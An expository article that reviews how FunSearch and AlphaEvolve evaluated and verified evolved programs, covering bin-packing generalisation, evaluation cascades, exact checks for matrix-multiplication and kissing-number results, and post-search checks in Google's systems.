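| Second FunSearch heuristic | 5.20% | 5.12% | 4.22% | 3.84% |

The second heuristic was slightly better with 120 items but clearly worse with 250. Choosing between them on OR1 alone would have meant picking the one that was worse on all the larger problems. These are test-set results, so they don't show how the FunSearch team chose, but the validation set had the same number of items as OR2 and would probably have favoured the main heuristic too.

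Sim and colleagues also tried to improve the constants in the main heuristic with a standard tuning program, using five problems of the kind it had trained on. The tuned version did worse on all four test sets. On OR2, its result rose from 4.19% to 6.06%, the same as best fit. Five problems may have been too few to distinguish constants that work well in general from constants that happened to suit those five.

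### Other kinds of items

All of FunSearch's bin-packing tests used item sizes from the same distribution as in training. To test the heuristics more widely, Sim and colleagues collected 6,064 problems from 12 datasets. They compared five hand-designed heuristics with five that language models had helped to evolve, three of them from FunSearch.

Best fit came first overall, using an average of 5.85% more bins than the lower bound. FunSearch's main heuristic for the OR problems came second and was close to best fit on most datasets. The second FunSearch heuristic was the best on one dataset but did poorly overall. FunSearch's Weibull heuristic came last on every dataset, using an average of 113.21% more bins than the lower bound.

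The Weibull heuristic had passed its held-out tests on problems up to 20 times as large as those in training. Those tests varied the number of items but not their size distribution or the bin capacity, so they could not have revealed this weakness. The heuristic is still far better than best fit for items that follow that Weibull distribution.

To explain these results, Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, went through the main OR heuristic line by line. They found that its 11 conditions amount to a simple rule. If an item would leave at most about 7 units of space in a bin, it goes in the fullest such bin. Otherwise, it goes in the first bin that would have more than 21 units left.

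Suppose an item of size 50 arrives, and two open bins have 65 and 80 units of space. Best fit puts it in the first bin and leaves 15 units, which no later item can use because the smallest has size 20. The FunSearch heuristic puts it in the second bin and leaves 30 units, enough for a small item. Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed the same general strategy in several of their heuristics.

This strategy works only if enough items follow to fill the spaces it leaves. Herrmann and Pallez found that with fewer than 90 items, the heuristic did worse on average than best fit. On small problems, the Weibull heuristic did even worse. FunSearch's held-out tests had at least as many items as its training problems, and the heuristic's advantage grew with problem size. A test set of 50-item problems would have shown that best fit was still better at that size.

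The Weibull heuristic's code was much harder to understand than the code for the admissible sets. One line subtracts the previous bin's score from each bin's score, so the heuristic's choices depend on the order of the bins. Herrmann and Pallez had to run experiments and compare its decisions with those of another heuristic, item by item, before they could describe roughly what it does. They dispute, at least for this heuristic, the claim that FunSearch's programs tend to be interpretable.

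They then wrote their own version of the rule, with two adjustable thresholds. With the best thresholds for each distribution, it used 0.71% fewer bins on average than FunSearch's OR heuristic and 0.12% fewer than its Weibull heuristic. All their experiments, including the search for thresholds, took a few minutes on a laptop. They acknowledge that it may have helped to know beforehand that something better than best fit existed.

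This is a stricter comparison than the one with best fit, which doesn't use the distribution of item sizes. Herrmann and Pallez found no earlier work on these distributions, so perhaps nobody had tried to design a heuristic for them before FunSearch. They accept that FunSearch can produce useful heuristics automatically but argue that its bin-packing results aren't a mathematical discovery.

Ellenberg and colleagues examined how well functions evolved for the isosceles-triangle problem carry over to other grid sizes. Functions trained on small grids outperformed random priorities on much larger ones. Training on several sizes at once didn't improve this generalization in the basic version of the problem, but it did in a variant where opposite edges of the grid are joined.

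Ellenberg and colleagues also advise against testing only on evenly spaced sizes. In another variant, where the aim was to find small sets that can't be extended, a function trained on a 16 × 16 grid did much better on grids with an even number of rows than on those with an odd number. Testing it only on grids of 20, 30 and 40 rows would have hidden this weakness.

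## AlphaEvolve, 2025: tests of increasing difficulty

FunSearch ran every program on every input, which was practical because its tests usually took seconds. Google DeepMind designed AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, to handle tests that take hours as well. With tests that long, it is worth stopping a bad program's evaluation early, and AlphaEvolve lets users set up an evaluation cascade to do this.

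### Fewer programs and longer tests

FunSearch evolved one Python function of up to about 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can change a whole file in any programming language. Its prompts also contain much more, such as instructions, research papers and the results of earlier programs. Two stronger models write the code. Gemini 2.0 Flash quickly supplies many candidates, and Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally supplies better ones. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of programs instead of millions, so it can use far more computation to test each one.

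A useless program that goes through a test of 100 compute-hours wastes about 26,000 times as much machine time as FunSearch's 14-second average.

For many of the mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve's evaluator ran an evolved search program for a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, and scored the best object the program found. Tests that involve training a machine learning model can take far longer.

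AlphaEvolve can also split a test across many machines, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. The wait matters because each new program builds on earlier ones. One of AlphaEvolve's programs for matrix multiplication resulted from 15 changes. Fifteen 100-hour tests run one after another on a single machine would take about two months. Splitting each test across 100 machines would cut that to 15 hours, but the tests would still use 1,500 compute-hours. Stopping the tests of bad programs early reduces the total computation.

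### The cascade and its missing details

Users can define a cascade, a series of groups of test cases that increase in difficulty. A program reaches the next group only if it has achieved "sufficiently promising results" on all the earlier ones. AlphaEvolve also runs each new program on a small scale before the main test cases to catch faulty programs.

In pseudocode, the procedure looks roughly like this:

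```
evaluate(program):
    run program on a small scale
    if it is faulty: stop

    for stage = 1 to number_of_stages:
        result[stage] = run program on tests[stage]
        if result[stage] < threshold[stage]: stop

    return all results
```

Novikov and colleagues don't give the number of stages, the thresholds or the share of programs that pass each stage, and Google DeepMind has not released the code. They also don't say whether the thresholds change during a search. A fixed threshold of 0.5 might reject most programs at the start but hardly any once typical programs score 0.8. A relative threshold, such as requiring a score in the top quarter of those so far, stays selective as the programs improve.

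The white paper also doesn't specify what happens to a program that stops partway through the tests. Its outline of the main loop adds every new program to the database, but the caption below mentions adding only promising ones. If the database keeps stopped programs, AlphaEvolve has to compare their scores with those of programs that took more tests.

Luo and colleagues measured how much harm such comparisons can do. They took 24 completed searches in which every program had answered all 300 questions, then recalculated the scores as if most programs had answered only 60. The first ten programs kept their full scores. The 60 questions were those on which earlier programs had differed most, so an average over them was not on the same scale as an average over all 300.

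With these raw averages, the ten programs that appeared best were on average 0.0102 points worse than the true top ten. Estimating the missing answers with a statistical model reduced the gap to 0.0043, although the two sets of scores correlated almost equally well with the true ones (0.865 and 0.862). A cascade whose later tests are harder could misrank programs in the same way, because a program that stopped after the easy tests might have a higher average than one that went on to the harder tests.

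### Cascades with published rules

Other researchers using AlphaEvolve's approach have published more of these details. Poudel and colleagues store only the programs that complete their cascade. In their main run, the first test after the code check used 2% of the benchmark and the next used 5%. They weighted the smaller test at 0.25 and the larger one at 0.75 in the search score.

*Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026) describes an AlphaEvolve search for programs that shorten prompts while keeping the information needed to answer questions. The first stage runs each program on two samples without calling a language model. A later stage uses half the sample pool, and its threshold is the average accuracy with uncompressed text divided by the target compression ratio. If the uncompressed accuracy were 80% and the target were a fourfold reduction, a program would need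 only 20% to pass. Programs that pass all three stages are scored again on the full training set, so their final scores all come from the same questions and can be compared.

InfoQ (2026) reported in July that AlphaEvolve was generally available to Google Cloud customers. Customers run their own evaluators, so they must write any cascade themselves. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* recommends keeping each evaluation to about 10 minutes or less and using a cascade when the full test is resource-intensive. Google Cloud's *Experimentation best practices* suggests starting with about 100 programs and using thousands for hard problems. Evaluating 1,000 programs at 10 minutes each would take about a week on one machine.

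The recommended evaluator has three gates, which Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* lays out in order:

1. Validation checks the syntax and security of the code without running its main logic. A program that fails gets a huge penalty, such as minus one trillion, and skips the other tests.
2. Verification runs the program in an isolated environment and counts how many correctness tests it passes.
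3. Evaluation measures what the user wants to improve, such as speed or memory use.

Google gives somewhat inconsistent advice on scoring partly correct programs. In one place, it tells users to give any incorrect program a failure score, however fast the program is. But Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends a score of 0.8 for a program that passes four of five tests, because AlphaEvolve ignores programs that have no score. A user can follow both recommendations by giving partly correct programs credit for the tests they pass but none for speed, and by scoring every correct program higher.

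### Grades from a language model and multiple scores

Some desirable properties, such as simplicity, are hard to measure with ordinary code, so AlphaEvolve can have a language model grade them in a separate call. The user can add the grade to the program's other scores, so that it influences the search, or can discard any program that doesn't meet a criterion.

Whether readability is a score or a gate matters for a program that is fast but very hard to read. If readability is one score among several, the program can stay in the database because of its speed, and later programs may use the same good idea in simpler code. A readability gate would reject the program, and its idea would be lost.

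Novikov and colleagues don't report how often the grader made mistakes or which experiments used it. Google Cloud now advises against using a language model's direct grades as the score that guides the search, because they are slow, noisy and easy to exploit. It suggests having an expert compare pairs of outputs and fitting a simple statistical formula to the expert's choices. The formula always gives the same output the same score and needs no further calls to a language model.

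AlphaEvolve can also optimize several scores at once, whereas FunSearch optimized only one. Novikov and colleagues found that this often improved results even when they cared about only one score. They suggest that programs that do well on different scores tend to work differently, so including them in prompts leads to more varied candidates. They don't report an experiment that tests this explanation.

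Google Cloud recommends using at most three to five scores. The service keeps the best program on each score, along with any program for which no other is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. With too many scores, nearly every program qualifies, so selection no longer guides the search.

Multiple scores also make it harder to decide which programs in a cascade are promising. If the early tests measure speed and a later one measures memory use, the cascade would reject a slow program before measuring the very low memory use that makes it valuable.

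### Testing programs that search for multiplication methods

Novikov and colleagues say they used the cascade in their work on matrix multiplication. The usual way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven but needs more additions. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of the usual 64. Fewer multiplications matter because the entries can themselves be large blocks, which take much longer to multiply than to add.

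Methods of this kind have the form

AB = L₁(A)R₁(B)P₁ + L₂(A)R₂(B)P₂ + … + Lᵣ(A)Rᵣ(B)Pᵣ.

Each L is a weighted sum of entries of matrix A, and each R is a weighted sum of entries of B, both with fixed weights. Multiplying the two sums gives one number, and the fixed matrix P determines where that number goes in the answer. The number of terms, r, is the method's rank and equals the number of multiplications it needs.

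AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for these coefficients. It began with a standard program that starts from random coefficients and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the error. The evaluator tested each evolved program in stages through the cascade, on a set of target matrix sizes with several random seeds for each size. The seed determines the starting coefficients, so different seeds can lead to different results.

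For each size, the evaluator measured the lowest rank the program reached and the share of seeds that reached it.

| Program | Lowest rank for 4 × 4 matrices | Seeds that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 49 | 1 of 20 |
| B | 49 | 12 of 20 |
| C | 48 | 1 of 20 |

If the evaluator used only the lowest rank, A and B would tie, although B is much more reliable. Because it also uses the share of seeds that reach that rank, the search can favour B and build on small improvements long before any program reaches rank 48.

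A cascade could easily reject program C. If C has a 5% chance of reaching rank 48 with each seed, 20 new seeds would find a rank-48 method only 64% of the time, and four seeds only 19% of the time. A gate that required rank 48 within four seeds would therefore reject C in about four out of five tests. An early stage could instead use smaller matrices, on which a good program succeeds more often. Novikov and colleagues don't report which matrix sizes or how many seeds they used at each stage.

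### Why a tiny error is not good enough

The search programs work with decimal numbers, and a method with a very small error can still be wrong. A smaller problem than matrix multiplication shows this. Suppose the aim is to compute two results from the numbers a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂:

- a₁b₁
- a₁b₂ + a₂b₁

Done directly, this takes three multiplications, and no exact method of the kind described above takes fewer. But two multiplications can come very close. Choose a small number ε and compute

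- p = a₁b₁
- q = (a₁ + εa₂)(b₁ + εb₂).

Then p is the first result, and (q − p)/ε = a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ + εa₂b₂, which is the second result plus a small error.

If a₁ = 3, a₂ = 5, b₁ = 2 and b₂ = 4, the second result should be 22. With ε = 0.001, the two-multiplication method gives 22.02. Making ε smaller reduces the error but never eliminates it. The method would get an almost perfect search score if the score were based only on the size of the error, although no exact method with two multiplications exists.

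To avoid this, AlphaEvolve's evaluator rounded every coefficient to the nearest integer or half-integer. In the example, this changes ε from 0.001 to 0 inside the brackets, while the 1/ε outside them remains 1,000. Then q equals p, so the method gives 0 instead of 22, which makes its error obvious.

Rounding can also turn a nearly exact method into an exact one, for example by changing a coefficient of 0.4998 to 0.5. Once all the coefficients are integers or half-integers, a computer can check the method exactly. For 4 × 4 matrices, it checks 4,096 equations (16 × 16 × 16), one for each combination of an entry from A, an entry from B and an entry in the answer.

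The rounding rule can also reject correct methods. *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2026) lists an exact 48-multiplication method whose coefficients include 3/8 and 1/8. Rounding would change these to 1/2 and 0, so the evaluator would reject the method as written.

To make such rejections less likely, the researchers prompted the model to favour solutions close to integers. One evolved program penalised coefficients that were far from integers and half-integers, and the penalty grew stronger as the program ran. The rounding rule and the prompt thus affected which methods AlphaEvolve looked for as well as which it accepted.

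### The 48-multiplication record

AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs when applied twice. The new method's coefficients are complex numbers. AlphaEvolve also lowered the best known number of multiplications for 13 other matrix sizes, for example from 93 to 90 for 4 × 5 by 5 × 6 matrices. It matched the record of 23 for 3 × 3 matrices.

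Novikov and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve as the first method to find a rank-48 algorithm for 4 × 4 complex matrices. MaplePrimes' *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* objects that this could mislead readers, because a 1968 trick by the mathematician Shmuel Winograd also needs only 48 multiplications. It relies on the identity

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂.

On its own this saves no multiplications, but x₁x₂ depends only on a row of the first matrix and y₁y₂ only on a column of the second, so each can be computed once and reused. Each of the 16 entries of the answer takes two new multiplications, and each of the four rows and four columns also takes two, for a total of 32 + 8 + 8 = 48.

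Winograd's identity is true only if the order of multiplication doesn't matter, which holds for numbers but not for matrices. It therefore can't be used on matrices divided into blocks, whereas AlphaEvolve's method can. Novikov and colleagues mention this distinction in a footnote.

The claim to be first is also open to question for methods that do work on blocks. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) note in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* that Igor Kaporin had announced a similar result in 2024. His method can't be rewritten without complex numbers, but AlphaEvolve's can. A month after Google DeepMind's announcement, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) gave a version of it with only rational coefficients (whole numbers and fractions).

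Dumas and colleagues later made the rational version more accurate. Even an exact method gives slightly wrong answers when a computer rounds numbers, and for some methods these errors grow quickly with matrix size. For n × n matrices, the improved method's error bound grows roughly as n^2.335, compared with n^2.628 for the earlier rational version. The improved method needs about 21% more operations on large matrices. AlphaEvolve's evaluator scored only the number of multiplications and how reliably a program reached it, not this kind of accuracy.

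As of November 2026, the University of Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm* still lists 48 as the lowest known number of multiplications, and Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists 47 as an unsolved problem. Epoch AI accepts only exact coefficients in proposed solutions and rejects any decimal numbers. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, found a 47-multiplication method for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0, but it doesn't work for ordinary numbers.

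*Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition* (Agarwal, 2026) proved that any shorter method must change at least 13 terms in one known 48-term version. Small changes to that version therefore cannot produce a 47-term method, though a very different one might exist.

*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a preprint in which OpenAI presents a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The exponent concerns how the work grows for very large matrices, which is a different question from how many multiplications 4 × 4 matrices need. For 4 × 4 matrices, an exponent of 9/4 implies only that they need at least 23, since 4^(9/4) is about 22.6.

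### What AlphaEvolve's ablations tested

Novikov and colleagues removed several parts of AlphaEvolve, one at a time, to see how much each contributed. They did this for matrix multiplication and for the kissing number problem, which is to find the largest number of equal spheres that can touch another sphere of the same size without overlapping.

| Part removed | What AlphaEvolve did instead | Matrix multiplication | Kissing numbers |
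|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Started from the initial program every time | tested | tested |
| Context in the prompt | Left out background on the problem | tested | tested |
| Meta-prompts | Did not let the model improve its own instructions | tested | not tested |
| Full-file evolution | Changed only the formula for measuring error | tested | not tested |
| Stronger models | Used a single small model | tested | not tested |

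The AlphaEvolve paper plots the average result of three runs of each version of the system against the compute used. The full system did best on both problems, and the paper concludes that every part tested made a significant difference.

These parts did not include the cascade, the language model's grades or the use of multiple scores. The matrix-multiplication runs presumably all used the cascade, since it was part of the evaluator for that task. The published results therefore don't show how much computation the cascade saved or whether it rejected any good programs.

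### Evidence from open reimplementations

There appears to be no published ablation of staged testing in OpenEvolve, the open reimplementation that Poudel and colleagues used. They estimated an eightfold saving by comparing the cascade with full tests that they didn't run.

*CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes another open system, which does well without a cascade. The system runs each program once, with time and memory limits, and scores it zero if it fails. It matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine mathematical problems. With the same models and budgets, it also found better solutions than OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, also open, on six of the nine. These results don't isolate the effect of staging, because the systems differ in many ways and the paper's ablations tested how the system generates new programs but not the evaluator. Still,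 a cascade is clearly not essential for problems like these.

*ShinkaEvolve* (2025) reports an ablation of one kind of gate, a filter that compares the text of each proposed program with earlier ones and rejects it, without needing to run it, if the similarity score is above 0.95. On a circle-packing problem, the search did substantially better with the filter than without it. Asking a language model to judge novelty as well added little. However, the filter removes near-copies rather than programs that do badly on an easy test.

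*CVEvolve* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a system that develops programs for processing scientific images, adds a test on held-out data after each round. The researchers found that this test helped them identify programs that worked better on new data than later, over-optimized ones. But the test doesn't stop a program from reaching one that needs more computation, so this isn't an experiment on cascades either.

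In the closest thing to an ablation, Luo and colleagues found that a cascade scored nearly as well as full evaluation. They used two related search systems, ShinkaEvolve and AdaEvolve. In the cascade, a program went on to the full set of questions only if its first score met a top-quarter threshold. They also tried testing each program on a random half of the questions, and not testing at all. The table shows average scores on separate test questions. The budget is the share of all possible tests that each method used.

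| Method | ShinkaEvolve score | Budget used | AdaEvolve score | Budget used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 0.697 | 84% | 0.709 | 99% |
| Cascade | 0.695 | 47% | 0.701 | 56% |
| Random half | 0.691 | 42% | 0.689 | 49% |
| No tests | 0.504 | 0% | 0.591 | 0% |

Full testing used less than the whole budget because programs that failed to load cost nothing.

The search clearly needed some test results, since scores fell sharply without them, but whether it needed stages is less clear. The cascade scored slightly higher than the random half in both systems, though it also ran more tests. The differences of 0.004 and 0.012 could easily be due to chance, because each setting had only three runs and scores on one benchmark varied by about 0.1 from run to run. Most of the saving seems to come from running fewer tests, whether or not the search reserves the full set for the best programs.

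The saving also depends on whether one counts tests or tokens. In ShinkaEvolve, the cascade ran 55% as many tests as full evaluation but used 66% as many tokens. Better programs tended to make the language model read and write more text per question, so the programs that passed the early tests also took more tokens to test.

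## AlphaEvolve, 2025: what was checked after the search

A cascade reduces the computation a search needs, but a high search score is still the only evidence that the winning program is good. Before relying on the program, people had to check what the score didn't measure. The table covers AlphaEvolve's four uses in Google's computing systems and its best-known result in geometry.

| Application | Search score | What the score left open | Final check |
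|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre scheduling | Results in a simulator with past workloads | New workloads and real machines | Newer, unseen data, then measurements in Google's data centres |
| Matrix multiplication on TPUs | Running time on half of the collected matrix shapes | Speed on other shapes | The other half of the shapes |
| TPU circuit | Chip area and power use | Whether every output is still right | Verification methods and review by the chip's designers |
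| FlashAttention code | Running time, with outputs compared on random inputs | Rare inputs | Confirmation by human experts |
| Spheres in 11 dimensions | Total overlap, in decimal arithmetic | Whether tiny overlaps remain | An exact test with whole numbers |

### Ranking machines for new jobs

Software called Borg assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, it can't take more jobs, and those processors are stranded. Novikov and colleagues used an early version of AlphaEvolve to improve the rule that ranks machines for each new job.

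For each machine, let c be the share of its free processors that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The evolved rule gives the machine a score of

−(c + m + c/m + m/c),

and Borg favours the machine with the highest score. The last two terms are smallest when c and m are equal, so the rule prefers machines on which the job uses processors and memory in balance. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of both.

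Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory.

| Machine | Free processors | Free memory | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3 |
| B | 2 | 32 GB | 1 | 0.25 | −5.5 |
| C | 1.6 | 6.4 GB | 1.25 | 1.25 | −4.5 |

The rule correctly puts A first. But it also ranks C above B, even though the job fits on B and not on C.

Even a bad ranking by AlphaEvolve's rule cannot send a job to a machine that is unable to run it, because the rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found suitable. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (2015) explains that the scheduler first looks for machines that could run the job and then scores those. It leaves out a machine without enough room for the job unless it could make room by stopping less important work. Novikov and colleagues therefore call the resulting decisions "effectively correct by construction".

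A bad ranking could still strand more resources than the old one, so the researchers had to test how well the rule worked. During the search, a simulator scored rules using historical snapshots of Google's workloads and machines. The researchers then tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used. This was a sensible held-out set because a scheduling rule has to work on jobs that arrive after it is developed.

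A simulator can also leave out something that matters on real machines. Google introduced the rule in all its data centres and then measured its effect. The rule recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, in line with the simulator's results. Novikov and colleagues report that by May 2025 the rule had been in use for more than a year.

The AlphaEvolve paper doesn't say whether some machines kept the old rule for comparison. The gain is so small that other changes in the data centres could easily affect the measurement, although its agreement with the simulator makes a coincidence less likely.

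Google chose this rule over one from deep reinforcement learning, partly because engineers can read and debug it. The code is only seven lines long, so a reader can quickly see, for instance, that it would divide by zero for a job that requested no memory, and can check whether Borg ever receives such jobs.

### Choosing tile sizes for matrix multiplication

A kernel is a small, heavily used program that runs on an accelerator such as Google's TPU. A kernel that multiplies large matrices processes them in smaller blocks called tiles. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and details of the chip. AlphaEvolve evolved a heuristic that chooses the tile size for a kernel used in training Gemini.

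The evaluator measured the kernel's running time on real TPUs, so the results did not depend on the accuracy of a simulator. To test whether the heuristic would also work for other matrix shapes, Novikov and colleagues collected realistic shapes from people who used the kernel, gave half of them to the search and kept the other half for evaluation.

The new heuristic made the kernel 23% faster on average than the existing expert-designed heuristic did, and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. If 23% faster means about 19% less time, the kernel had accounted for roughly 5% of training time.

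The published figure covers all the shapes together. A separate figure for the held-out half would have shown whether the heuristic was better on the shapes it had been evolved on. Both halves came from the same users, so the test gives little evidence of how the heuristic would perform on shapes that a very different future model might need.

Novikov and colleagues say that this kernel is also correct by construction, because AlphaEvolve changed only the tile size and not the mathematical operation. Similarly, FunSearch's skeleton prevented a poor priority function from producing an invalid cap set.

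The guarantee depends on the fixed code working for every tile size the heuristic might choose. Suppose a matrix has 1,000 rows and the old heuristic always used tiles of 200 or 250 rows, which divide 1,000 evenly. A new heuristic that picks 256 leaves a last tile with 232 rows. If the kernel handles partial tiles wrongly, the new heuristic will expose a previously unnoticed bug.

Different tile sizes can also change the rounding, because they change the order in which a kernel adds numbers. In single-precision arithmetic, a common format for decimal numbers, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. Two correct versions of a kernel may therefore give slightly different results, though the differences are usually harmless.

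### A smaller circuit for a TPU

AlphaEvolve also rewrote part of the design for an arithmetic circuit in a TPU to reduce the circuit's area and power use without changing what it does. Engineers had already optimised the design heavily, but AlphaEvolve found some unnecessary bits to remove.

For example, the sum of two 8-bit numbers is at most 510, which fits in 9 bits. If a circuit has 12 bits for the result, the top three are always zero, so a designer can remove them. Removing a fourth would make every sum above 255 wrong.

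A computer can test a circuit with two 8-bit inputs on all 65,536 input combinations. Two 32-bit inputs have about 18 billion billion combinations, which would take nearly 600 years to test at a billion per second. For larger circuits, engineers can use formal verification, which proves mathematically that two designs always give the same output for the same inputs.

Novikov and colleagues say only that the final proposal had to pass "robust verification methods", without specifying whether these included a formal proof. The TPU's designers also confirmed that the change was correct, and Google included it in an upcoming chip. A strict check matters more here than for the scheduling rule, which Google could replace in software, because an error can't be removed from chips that have already been made.

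The tools that later turn the design into a detailed circuit independently made the same simplification, so the finished chip would probably have lacked those bits anyway. Measuring what AlphaEvolve added would require comparing the circuits after those tools had run. Novikov and colleagues give no figures for the area or power saved and present the result mainly as evidence that AlphaEvolve can find such improvements early in the design process.

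### Rare inputs in FlashAttention

FlashAttention is a fast way to compute attention in a language model. AlphaEvolve edited the low-level code a compiler had produced for it and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. The goal was to reduce the running time for one widely used model on GPUs.

These edits could change any part of the calculation, so no fixed code guaranteed correct results. The evaluator therefore ran each edited version on random inputs and compared its outputs with those of the original, which served as a trusted reference. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* likewise tells customers of the commercial service to start from functionally correct code, which gives them a reference for comparison.

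Tests on random inputs can miss serious errors. One step in attention turns a list of scores into weights that add up to 1, by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Scores of 2 and 0 give weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. In single precision, e to any power above about 88.7 is too large to represent, so standard code first subtracts the largest score from every score. Mathematically, this leaves the weights unchanged.

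Suppose an edit removes the subtraction. The program gets slightly faster and still gives the right weights for ordinary scores. But scores of 100 and 98, which should also give 0.88 and 0.12, make it divide infinity by infinity. If the random test inputs produce only scores between −5 and 5, running more tests will not reveal this error.

Even when random tests can reach the faulty case, it may take a very large number of them to find it. If an error affects one input in a million, a thousand random tests will miss it 99.9% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching it requires about three million. In a model that processes a billion inputs, the error would occur about a thousand times.

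Searching for faster programs makes such errors more likely to remain, because removing a safeguard often saves time. Developers can add tests with very large, very small or identical values, but they have to think of the right cases.

Human experts confirmed that the final version of the code was correct for all possible inputs, but Novikov and colleagues don't describe how. Someone who knows the algorithm would notice a missing subtraction by reading the code, whatever the test inputs were.

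FlashAttention itself became 32% faster, and the code around it 15% faster. The speedup for the whole module must lie somewhere in between.

### An exact test for 593 spheres

AlphaEvolve improved the best known result for the kissing number problem in 11 dimensions by finding an arrangement of 593 spheres that touch a central sphere, up from 592.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes how the search scored each program. The program proposed a fixed number of directions, and the evaluator placed a sphere of radius 1 in each direction, touching the central sphere. Two of these spheres overlapped if the distance d between their centres was less than 2, and the evaluator added up a penalty of 2 − d for each overlapping pair.

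This score gives a program credit for reducing an overlap even if the program can't yet remove it. But a total very close to zero doesn't prove that no overlaps remain, just as a tiny error didn't prove that a matrix-multiplication method was correct.

For the final check, AlphaEvolve produced 593 points with whole-number coordinates, none at the origin. Novikov and colleagues proved that such points give a valid arrangement if the smallest distance between any two of them is at least the distance from the origin to the farthest point.

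This follows from the triangle formed by the origin and any two of the points. The side between the two points is at least as long as either of the other sides, so the angle opposite it, at the origin, is at least as large as either of the other angles. The three angles add up to 180°, so the angle at the origin is at least 60°. Two spheres that touch the central sphere in directions at least 60° apart can't overlap.

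The same test works for circles in a plane. For the points (0, 10), (9, 3), (6, −8), (−6, −8) and (−9, 3), the largest squared distance from the origin is 100, and the smallest squared distance between two points is 130. Since 130 is more than 100, five equal circles can touch a central one in these directions without overlapping.

With whole-number coordinates, every squared distance is a whole number, so a computer can do the entire test without rounding. For 593 points, it has to compare the points in each of 175,528 pairs. As with FunSearch's cap set, anyone can repeat the test, because the researchers published the coordinates and their checking code.

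The test can reject valid arrangements. For example, six circles fit exactly around a seventh, with every angle between adjacent circles equal to 60°. But no two points with whole-number coordinates in the plane make an angle of exactly 60° at the origin, so no set of six such points can pass. Whole numbers could describe the 593-sphere arrangement because it has a little room to spare.

The test also doesn't show that 593 is the maximum. The best proven upper limit was 868, and other AI agents have since found larger arrangements. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes how agents on EinsteinArena, a platform where they build on one another's solutions, reached 594 and then 604. To reach 594, they first found an arrangement that was almost valid numerically, then turned it into an exact structure that the platform's verifier could certify.

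Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions*, used another AI system to improve the lower bound in 19 other dimensions. They relied mainly on exact arithmetic with whole numbers and fractions. In 25 dimensions, where the new arrangement has 197,580 spheres, one more than before, they also used interval arithmetic, which calculates a range certain to contain each true value. If the whole range satisfies a condition, the true value does too.

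### Constructions meant to work for every prime

Some of AlphaEvolve's mathematical results are recipes that should work for infinitely many cases. No evaluator can run them all.

One problem was to find the smallest possible Kakeya set, which is a set of points that contains a line in every direction. The points have coordinates from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime number, and sums wrap around as they do in the cap set problem. Georgiev and colleagues had the evaluator run each program on many large primes and average the results, after adjusting for the size of p. This favoured programs that worked for many primes, but it couldn't prove that a program worked for every prime.

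In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a way to build sets for primes p that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The sets have (2p³ + 7p² − 1)/8 points, or 53 of the 125 points when p = 5, which slightly improved on the best earlier bound. For constructions like this one, the researchers asked Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, for a formula and a proof, then compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes. To be certain, they used another system, AlphaProof, to translate a proof into a form the proof checker Lean could verify.

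In four dimensions, Deep Think gave only an approximate formula for the size, so the researchers couldn't compare it with exact counts. The proof also used mathematics that was too difficult for AlphaProof. The researchers checked this proof and the one for five dimensions by hand.

### A valid result that was not a record

The AlphaEvolve white paper reports a small improvement on a problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, which describe functions as mixtures of waves. For a function f, A(f) is the distance from zero beyond which f is never negative. The problem is to find the largest constant C such that A(f) times the same quantity for the transform is at least C whenever f is symmetric and both f and its transform are negative at zero.

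A single suitable function gives an upper bound on C, and smaller bounds are better. Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521 by adjusting three coefficients in the earlier function.

The new bound was valid, but others had already found better ones. Georgiev and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with the white paper, list an earlier bound of 0.32831 and an announced but unpublished one of 0.3102. The 0.32831 bound appears to come from work by Henry Cohn and Felipe Gonçalves that *New Sign Uncertainty Principles* cited in 2020, five years before AlphaEvolve's announcement.

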